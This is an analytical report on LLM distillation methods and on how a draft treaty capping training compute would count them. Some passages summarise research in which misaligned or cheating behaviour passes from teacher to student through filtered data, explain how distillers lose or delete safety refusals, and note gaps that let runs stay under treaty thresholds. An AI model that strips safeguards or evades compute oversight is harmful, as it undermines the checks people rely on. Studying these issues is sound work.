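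A simple model shows how fast this gets worse. Suppose the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step and never recovers. Over a session of T steps, it spends roughly εT²/2 steps off course on average. If ε is 0.001, that is about 5 steps in a session of 100 and about 19 in a session of 200. If the student could recover within two steps, it would be about 0.2 and 0.4. Doubling the session length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course when the student can't recover, but only doubles it when the student can, so the ability to recover matters more as tasks get longer.

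### Correcting the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade text that the student wrote itself. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained.) *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares the method to a chess coach who grades every move a novice makes. Ordinary reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach and finding out only who won, while copying traces is like watching a grandmaster play from positions that a novice never reaches.

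In each round, the student first writes an attempt at a problem. The teacher then reads the attempt in a single pass, without writing anything, and returns the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. For each token yₜ, the training software computes

dₜ = log pₜ(yₜ) − log qₜ(yₜ)

where pₜ is the student's distribution and qₜ the teacher's, as before. Finally, training makes tokens with a high dₜ less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 60 percent and the teacher would have given it 1 percent, dₜ is log 60, or about 4.1, which is a heavy penalty. If both gave it 90 percent, dₜ is zero and nothing changes.

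Averaged over what the student writes, dₜ equals the divergence D(pₜ ‖ qₜ). Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises D(qₜ ‖ pₜ), which swaps the two distributions. This penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, which pushes a small student to attempt more approaches than it can handle. On-policy training penalises the student only for writing what the teacher would be unlikely to write, so the student can settle on one approach to which the teacher gives high probability.

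Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the marking with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is that none remain because they melt. The student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The tokens that began the misguided phrases received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because the teacher would also have predicted it given the preceding arithmetic. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single score, without showing where it went wrong.

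The training text contains the student's own mistakes, so the student also learns what the teacher would do after them, which it would not learn by copying the teacher.

Alibaba compared the method with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained on its teachers' outputs. The table gives percentage scores and the chip time used in each further training stage.

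| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teachers' outputs | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the chip time, though that figure excludes the chip time Alibaba used to train the teachers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. It bases this on AIME 2024, where the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent with distillation, a difference of one problem out of 30, and did not rise with reinforcement learning.

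Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with the same base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher traces brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using roughly 77,000 problems, then raised it to 70 percent. The lab extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million traces to reach 70 percent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation took one-ninth of the computation if the traces already existed and one-thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. Both ratios assume that the fine-tuning trend continues well past the measured data.

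Their second experiment involved no extrapolation. They trained the base model by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used roughly 50 to 100 times less computation. In another run, the copy roughly matched the teacher after 5,120 graded attempts at a single problem. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that teaching a strategy takes little computation once it is found.

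The method can only adjust things that the student already sometimes writes, so both groups began with ordinary fine-tuning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher must also have compatible ways of thinking, and that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it can do something new to the student. A blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), summarises research in which the token-by-token version proved brittle on long tasks, where copying is also weakest.

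### On-policy distillation in 2026

Many of this year's open-weight models rely on the method, but mainly to combine models that their developers trained themselves. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model, a step that replaced its earlier mixed reinforcement-learning stage. Moonshot did the same with nine in-house teachers for Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent commentary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five. According to the latter, simpler ways of merging often improve one skill at another's expense.

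Developers differ in how much of the teacher's probability distribution they use. DeepSeek compares student and teacher across the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position, because it found that single-token estimates often made training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialist models using only one number per position, the probability the teacher gave to the token the student chose.

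These developers own the teachers, so they can read every logit. The popularity of on-policy distillation therefore doesn't show that Chinese laboratories depend on American models for it. The method would also work for a capped state using any foreign open-weight model that has the same tokenizer as the state's student model.

### Correction through a text-only API

The standard form of on-policy distillation does not work through a text-only API. But one probability per token was enough for Motif 3, so an API that let customers look up the probability of text they had submitted would give a distiller most of what it needs, as long as the tokenizers matched.

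A teacher can also correct a student through text alone. In one of the set-ups in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, the student works through a task, and the teacher then rewrites individual actions, given the student's history up to that point. After each round of training, the researchers collect new histories from the improved student. Any API accepts these histories because they are ordinary text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* instead trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then rewards the student for answers that the second model classifies as the teacher's.

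The most direct evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who compared their text-based rubric method with logit-based distillation, using the same open-weight teacher, student and problems. Averaged over four mathematics contests, the student initially scored 15.6 percent and the teacher 56.5 percent. Logits raised the student's score to 32.8 percent, closing 42 percent of the gap, and rubrics raised it to 45.9 percent, closing 74 percent.

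They also tested how often each signal ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one. The rubric score did so 90 percent of the time, but the teacher's probability did so only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Apparently the teacher gave high probability to fluent but flawed reasoning, and low probability to sound reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

This experiment is not enough to conclude that text beats logits in general. Some competing methods did suspiciously badly. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gained less than two points, and an improved logit method scored below its developers' own figures, though those came from different data and test settings. The main comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the final answer. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that withholding logits is enough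 to prevent correction.

### Manuals for a model that does no training

A stronger model can help a weaker one without changing the weaker model's parameters. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve sample problems and write a note on each method it used, with a short description of when the method applies. Given a new problem, the smaller model reads the descriptions, picks the notes that look useful and answers with those notes in its context.

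They tested this on four kinds of task. The average score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, rose from 73.0 to 80.0 percent. Most of the gain came from matching the columns of two tables after the column names in one had been scrambled. Its score on that task rose from 40.8 to 67.1 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gained 18 points on column matching and 12 on spatial reasoning, but nothing on word puzzles or competition mathematics.

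The size of the teacher's lead did not predict these gains. Haiku trailed Opus by nearly the same margin on spatial reasoning and word puzzles, but the notes closed half the gap on spatial reasoning and none of it on word puzzles. Notes helped when they applied to many problems and supplied a step that the student had been skipping. On the word puzzles, Haiku was already using the most popular trick in 87 percent of its answers. The mathematics notes were too narrow, and Haiku usually chose none of them.

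A stronger model could write software for a weaker one in the same way. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did far better with tools than without them, with no further training, though no stronger model wrote those tools. Neither manuals nor tools involve a training run, so a cap would not apply to either. The gains so far are patchy, and Ozdayi and Wadhwa did not test long agent tasks.

### Why the student still needs its own computing

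A developer can get tasks, scores and demonstrations from somebody else's model, but in reinforcement learning the student has to generate its own attempts, because the training adjusts how likely it is to repeat them. Interconnects makes this point against the idea that distillation explains Chinese progress, arguing that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning and that another model's text cannot replace them.

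In theory, a developer could train the student on another model's traces and correct for the mismatch between the models by weighting each trace by the student's probability of writing it divided by the other model's. But that weight is the product of the ratios for every token. If the student gives each token 1 percent less probability than the other model did, the weight of a 5,000-token trace falls to about 10⁻²², and the student learns essentially nothing from it. Without this weighting, the method is ordinary fine-tuning on traces.

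Reinforcement learning takes substantial computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's took about a fifth as much as pretraining its base model. Agents need ordinary computers as well as AI chips, because each attempt runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can use tools safely. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions hundreds of thousands of sandboxes running at once on a single cluster, and Moonshot created 51.2 million while training and evaluating Kimi K3.

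On-policy distillation takes less compute but has the same basic need. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that replacing one teacher with three frozen models lengthened each training step by only 20 percent, because the student's writing took most of the time. The large compute savings that Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab found also depend on a teacher that has already learned the strategy. DeepSeek had to train its specialists by reinforcement learning before it could distil them, and a capped state without a suitable open-weight teacher would have to do the same.

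## How much of the teacher's ability the student gets

A convenient measure of what distillation achieves is the share of the original score difference that it removes:

gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A value of 0 means training did not improve the student, 1 means the student matched its teacher, and a negative value means training made the student worse. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student closed 58 to 86 percent of its gap to R1, depending on the test. Two years earlier, researchers who trained students on ChatGPT's answers had mostly found values near or below zero.

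### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered almost 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly ones people had shared online, and trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger base model improved performance, but adding more of ChatGPT's answers did not.

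The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the student model also used a list 13 percent of the time before imitation training and 81 percent after, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. One student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong, and a crowd worker without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors.

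A narrower experiment worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained the 13-billion-parameter model on these alone. Its score on the test rose from 20 to 27, and ChatGPT scored 31, so

gap recovered = (27 − 20) / (31 − 20) = 64 percent

The same model's score fell from 20 to 15 when it was trained on the broad collection of conversations, so it recovered −45 percent of the gap. The two runs used the same teacher, student and test, and differed only in their training examples.

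Even the 64 percent is hard to interpret, because the ratio counts any rise in score, whatever the cause. Six thousand questions could have covered only a few of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from the model learning to answer briefly and directly about facts it had already partly learned. The ratio also means little when the teacher and student start with similar scores. If they are five points apart on a 30-problem contest, one lucky answer is worth two thirds of the gap.

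Comparing ratios across teachers can also mislead. Suppose a teacher that scores 60 raises a student from 40 to 52, recovering 60 percent of the gap. A newer teacher that scores 90 raises the same student from 40 to 60, recovering only 40 percent. A capped state would still prefer the newer teacher because the resulting student scores higher.

### What reasoning traces changed

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was no substitute for a better base model. Imitation later worked very well for DeepSeek's students, but they started from far better base models than those of 2023. *LIMO*'s traces produced poor results on an older Qwen model, which suggests that the base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's training data was also narrower, mostly mathematics and code, so it was more like the 6,000 targeted questions than the broad collection of conversations.

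The remaining difference is that R1 wrote out its reasoning. A confident tone doesn't make a chat answer more accurate, but the style of a reasoning trace is part of how the model solves the problem. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that when a student trained on long traces, the tokens whose ranking changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model distilled on a small number of examples used many more logical connectors than one trained by reinforcement learning, and was better at trying several approaches to a problem.

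### When a stronger teacher stops helping

A capped state would have a base model of limited size, while the foreign teachers it could query might keep improving. Its students would not necessarily improve at the same pace, because a student can learn less from a teacher that is too far ahead of it, a problem researchers call the capacity gap.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured how a teacher's ability affects its student's, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. One series of experiments paired students of fixed size with ten successively stronger teachers. Each model was scored by its loss, the average of −log p(token) on ordinary text, which is lower for better models. As the teachers got stronger, the students improved at first, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse.

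The researchers fitted a formula to the results. In slightly simplified notation, the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + M · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c) · (1 + (L_T / (d·L₀))^(1/f))^(−gf)

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The other letters are positive constants. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises M, because it is harder for the student to imitate. Better teachers keep helping if the student is large and trains on plenty of data, since the bracket is then small. With a small student, the growth of M eventually outweighs the fall in L_T.

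The formula does not include the teacher's size, because Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. The formula may not apply to fine-tuning on traces, because Busbridge and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining.

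Li and colleagues did use traces. They trained ten students on different teachers' solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests. The table compares four of the teachers. The first three wrote short solutions, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote long traces.

| Student | Taught by Qwen2.5-3B | By Qwen2.5-32B | By Qwen2.5-72B | By QwQ-32B-Preview |
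|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.4 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.9 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 |

The smallest student did best with the weakest teacher and got worse with each stronger one. The 32B student improved with each stronger teacher, but by very uneven amounts. Its second teacher was the same model as the student. Replacing that teacher with one more than twice as large added only 0.2 points, while replacing it with a reasoning model of the same size added almost 14. A reasonably large student may therefore gain much more from a teacher that has learned a new way of working than from one that is only bigger.

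Size is probably not the only reason small students did poorly. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics did better with long traces than a general model of the same size, which led Li and colleagues to suspect that small students lack background knowledge. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which learned a good deal from long traces, also started from a mathematics model. The 3B Qwen student did better with fewer long traces, averaging 45.9 when a fifth of its examples had them and 40.3 when all of them did.

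The capacity gap limits how much a capped state gains from better foreign teachers, but it does no harm, because a developer who gets worse results from the newest teacher can go back to an older one. The limit for a student trained with 10²⁴ operations is unknown. Such a student could be much more capable than any in these experiments, but its teachers would also be much more capable than the ones tested.

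### Facts and unfamiliar subjects

Both DeepSeek's 32B student and the one that Hong and colleagues trained with rubrics improved less on GPQA's science questions than on AIME, which suggests that distillation transfers factual knowledge less well than reasoning. This is to be expected, because checking a result helps with many kinds of problem, while a fact helps only with questions that depend on it and must appear somewhere in the student's training data. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that a typical imitation dataset is around a thousand times smaller than the text used for pretraining.

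In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how weaker models perform when they read a stronger model's reasoning trace, without any training. They cut each trace into ten parts, showed the reader progressively more of it, and made the reader answer immediately each time. On AIME problems, readers of very different ability did about equally well at every stage. In 94.5 percent of the cases where a reader eventually got the answer right, it did so only after the answer had appeared in the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the better readers were ahead from the start, and in 64.4 percent of cases the reader was right before the answer appeared.

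When the reader models continued the reasoning themselves, 88 percent of their eventual successes on AIME came before the trace had given the answer. A partial derivation was often enough for a weaker model to solve the problem. On the knowledge questions, the reader's existing knowledge mattered much more. The evidence about training is indirect, but it fits the pattern in the distillation results.

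Reasoning habits also carry over to subjects that the training data barely covers. DeepSeek's student closed more than half of its gap on GPQA with very few science examples. LIMO was trained only on mathematics problems, but Liu and colleagues found that the training also affected its answers to GPQA's science questions. Training can also damage skills it does not cover. In 2023, training on more conversational data lowered students' scores on some standard tests.

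### Long tasks

All these studies used problems with a single short answer, which a model can attempt in one go. An agent may have to take hundreds of steps, so small differences in reliability compound. In an invented example, a base model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, the distilled student 99.5 percent and the teacher 99.9 percent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Each model's chance of completing the task is then its per-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps.

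| Steps in the task | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 77% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 60.6% | 90.5% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 60.6% | 13% |

The student is equally skilled in every row, but the gap recovered falls from 79 to 13 percent as the task gets longer. An ability to recover from mistakes would slow the decline. Even so, a high gap recovered on contest mathematics is weak evidence that the student could replace its teacher on a week's worth of programming. The student is still much more useful than it was before distillation, since it succeeds more than four times as often at 100 steps.

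### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether distillation gives a student new abilities or brings out those its base model already had. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, the student's own pretraining sets its limit, and a cap restricts that pretraining directly. A state under the cap gains more from access to foreign models if distillation adds new abilities, because the student's limit then depends more on the teacher.

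One way to test this is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt will almost always fail on its first attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. To see whether the base models were just guessing, the researchers checked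 by hand one model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, by contrast, stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. The paper takes this as evidence that distillation brings in new ways of reasoning from the teacher.

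*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different explanation. The researchers trained a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model on traces from QwQ-32B, but only for problems the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. These traces could teach it better methods but should have contained little new knowledge. The student's score on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 percent on single attempts, but its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, built on the same base, kept its lead, solving 70.0 percent of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7 percent for the base model. The paper concluded that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge.

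That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and about 800,000 training samples, while the other student had at most 30,000, and either difference could explain the result. The lead on AIME was only four problems.

In another of their experiments, the student was a 1.5B base model and the teacher was a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 97.2 percent of MATH-500 and the teacher 97.0 percent, so the teacher could solve essentially nothing that the base model couldn't. But training the base model on the teacher's correct answers raised its single-attempt score from 62.6 to 74.2 percent, which closed 95 percent of the gap to the teacher's 74.8. Training it on its own correct answers raised the score by less than a point. When a teacher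 is ahead only because it solves the same problems more reliably, a student with the same base model can apparently gain nearly all of that reliability.

The two accounts are compatible, and Liu and colleagues found signs of both in the same answers. The distinction also depends on the task. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is already useful, though expensive to run, if a computer can check the answers automatically. It is nearly useless if a person would have to read all 256, and in that case distillation that makes it succeed every time has in effect given it a new ability.

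### Students that beat their teachers

Gudibande and colleagues expected an imitator's ability to be roughly limited by its teacher's, and DeepSeek's students all scored below R1. But the limit isn't strict, and Busbridge and colleagues found that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers. They call this weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a student with more capacity learns from a weaker teacher. Their fitted formula doesn't account for these cases, because its second term is always positive and so it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher.

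A developer can also train the student on more reliable answers than the teacher usually gives, by sampling several attempts at each problem and keeping only the correct ones. If the teacher solves a problem half the time, eight attempts have a 99.6 percent chance of including at least one correct solution. This works only where the developer can recognise a right answer.

Reinforcement learning after distillation can improve the student further, as DeepSeek expected with its own students. These routes matter most under a universal cap. Each requires a more capable student, a reliable check or further training, none of which the teacher supplied.

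### What happens to safeguards

Some of a provider's safeguards are part of the model, such as its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate, such as the software that screens queries and the staff who close suspicious accounts. A student learns only from what the teacher writes, so it doesn't acquire the separate safeguards. If the developer publishes the student's weights, nobody can reliably add those safeguards afterwards, because each user runs a private copy.

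Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that their students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Those answers came from everyday conversations. A dataset of mathematics and programming traces contains few refusals, and a distiller can delete them. DeepSeek's six students learned nothing from R1's second round of reinforcement learning, which was partly meant to make the model less harmful. Anthropic has warned that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The results from Gudibande and colleagues suggest that whether safeguards carry over depends mostly on which answers the distiller collects.

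### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing an unwanted trait from the training data can be harder than removing refusals. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. They call this subliminal learning.

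More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too, and used it as the teacher. Students trained on its number sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. In another test, the teacher wrote reasoning traces for school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed every trace with a wrong answer or any sign of bad behaviour. The students still gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the controls.

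The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or very closely matched ones, and a theorem in the paper helps to explain why. Suppose that both start from the same parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, towards some trait. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output on that input responds to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's output has changed by about JΔ, so if the student minimises squared error with a step size of η, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

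Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

For any input, the student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the student has a different base model, its J is different and the argument fails. The theorem covers a single small step, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its strength after thousands of steps.

Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in a text, and it scored 95.2 percent. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, which closed 48 percent of the gap with the teacher. In chess games that could be won only by cheating, students trained on number sequences from a cheating teacher tried to cheat 58.3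 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary distillation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions that came before each conversation. In one set-up, a student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in 12.9 percent when the researchers left them out, close to the untrained model's 8.9 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA for their students, so their results don't show whether the effect occurs without it.

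Transfer between different base models is weaker still, at least when the training data is numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little. A Llama student that had never named cats did so in a few percent of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named cats in 57 to 80 percent. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose, which is much closer to what distillers use.

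If a capped state trained its own base model on text from a foreign API, there would therefore be a fairly small risk of the model picking up hidden traits through meaningless patterns in the data. The risk would be greater if the state fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model on another model's outputs and both models had the same base. Reading the training data would not reveal the problem, so the state's developers would have to know where both models came from.

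## What distillation costs in compute, and how a cap would count it

A cap on training-run compute restrains distillation only if distillation uses enough compute to reach the cap. DeepSeek's recipe uses far less than the limit in any current proposal, as two approximations show.

### Estimating the operations

To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Training must also work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives

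training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the first formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these both formulas count only the active parameters. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. The formulas leave out the computation used to look back over earlier text, so they somewhat underestimate the compute for long reasoning traces.

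Take a student with 32 billion parameters and 800,000 samples, and assume 5,000 tokens per sample, a little under DeepSeek's average. That is 4 billion tokens, or 8 billion over two passes through the data:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

DeepSeek's actual averages, with two or three passes, give between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹.

Pretraining the base model took far more compute than the distillation. Alibaba says it pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of them, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 2,250 times as many as the distillation. On sixteen H100 chips, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the distillation would take 27 hours and the pretraining nearly seven years.

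Smaller recipes take even less compute. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on their 1,000 traces for 26 minutes on sixteen H100s. The chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations in that time, about a sixtieth of the example's total.

A cap counts all these operations equally, but some improve a model far more than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the score very little. Distillation is more extreme still, since DeepSeek's student gained most of its reasoning ability with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train its base model.

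### What the draft agreement would allow

The table repeats the three thresholds from the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and shows how many tokens a 32-billion-parameter model could train on before reaching each one.

| Threshold | Effect | Tokens for a 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need approval and monitoring | 52 billion |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs, meant for models that predate the agreement | 520 billion |
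| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 5.2 trillion |

Before starting a training run above the first threshold, the developer must hand over all its training code and data, with an estimate of the operations the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing and check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

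Training that uses less than 10²² FLOP is not subject to any oversight. The R1-style example uses about 15 percent of that, so the developer would not have to report it. A developer could enlarge the training set thirteenfold, to around 10 million traces, and stay under the threshold by making a single pass. A large student could also stay under it. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, could train on 45 billion tokens of another model's traces without approval.

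The limit of 10²³ operations is strict for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimate implies that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the limit. A state under the cap therefore could not repeat the training that produced DeepSeek's teacher model, but it could repeat the distillation that produced the student models, even with 130 times as much text.

Alibaba's comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. If its chips were H100s running at half their 16-bit peak speed, the distillation took about 3 × 10²¹ operations and the reinforcement learning about 3 × 10²². The monitoring threshold falls between the two, so the distillation would go unmonitored. These estimates are rough because chips often run well below half their peak speed during reinforcement learning.

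The draft does not mention distillation by name. Article II defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, including by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Generating traces does not change the teacher's parameters, so it would not count as a training run. The same article lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, and the approved list can cover such methods. The technical body could therefore leave distillation off the list, though the list applies only to monitored runs. Inspectors with access to all the data would have a reasonable chance of noticing a few hundred thousand reasoning traces.

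Article VIII restricts research, including research into ways to greatly reduce the computation that advanced systems need and into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. Research into better ways to distil general-purpose models would probably be restricted too. But a developer who follows the recipe DeepSeek published in 2025 is hardly doing research, and DeepSeek designed that recipe to make good small models, when there was no treaty to evade. The definitions also leave open whether the compute from successive training runs on the same model is counted together. If it isn't, a developer could stop at the limit and then continue training the model in a new run.

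The technical body could tighten much of this without renegotiating the agreement. If delay would create a security risk, its director-general may change thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how treaty inspectors might enforce limits on AI hardware, lists three other proposals that would ban large training runs. Their thresholds are looser, at 10²⁵ in one and 10²⁷ in the other two.

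### Three ways to count a distilled model

A treaty could count only the compute used to train the student, also count the compute used to generate its training data, or count both plus the compute used to train the teacher. These three rules give very different totals for the example.

| What counts | Total for the example | Status under the draft's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| The student's distillation run | 1.5 × 10²¹ | Unmonitored |
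| Also generating the traces | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10²¹ | Unmonitored |
| Also training the teacher | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The higher figure in the second row assumes that the developer discards three traces for each one it keeps. Most of the third row's total is the teacher's training, since Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. None of the totals includes the base model's pretraining, which the draft treats separately.

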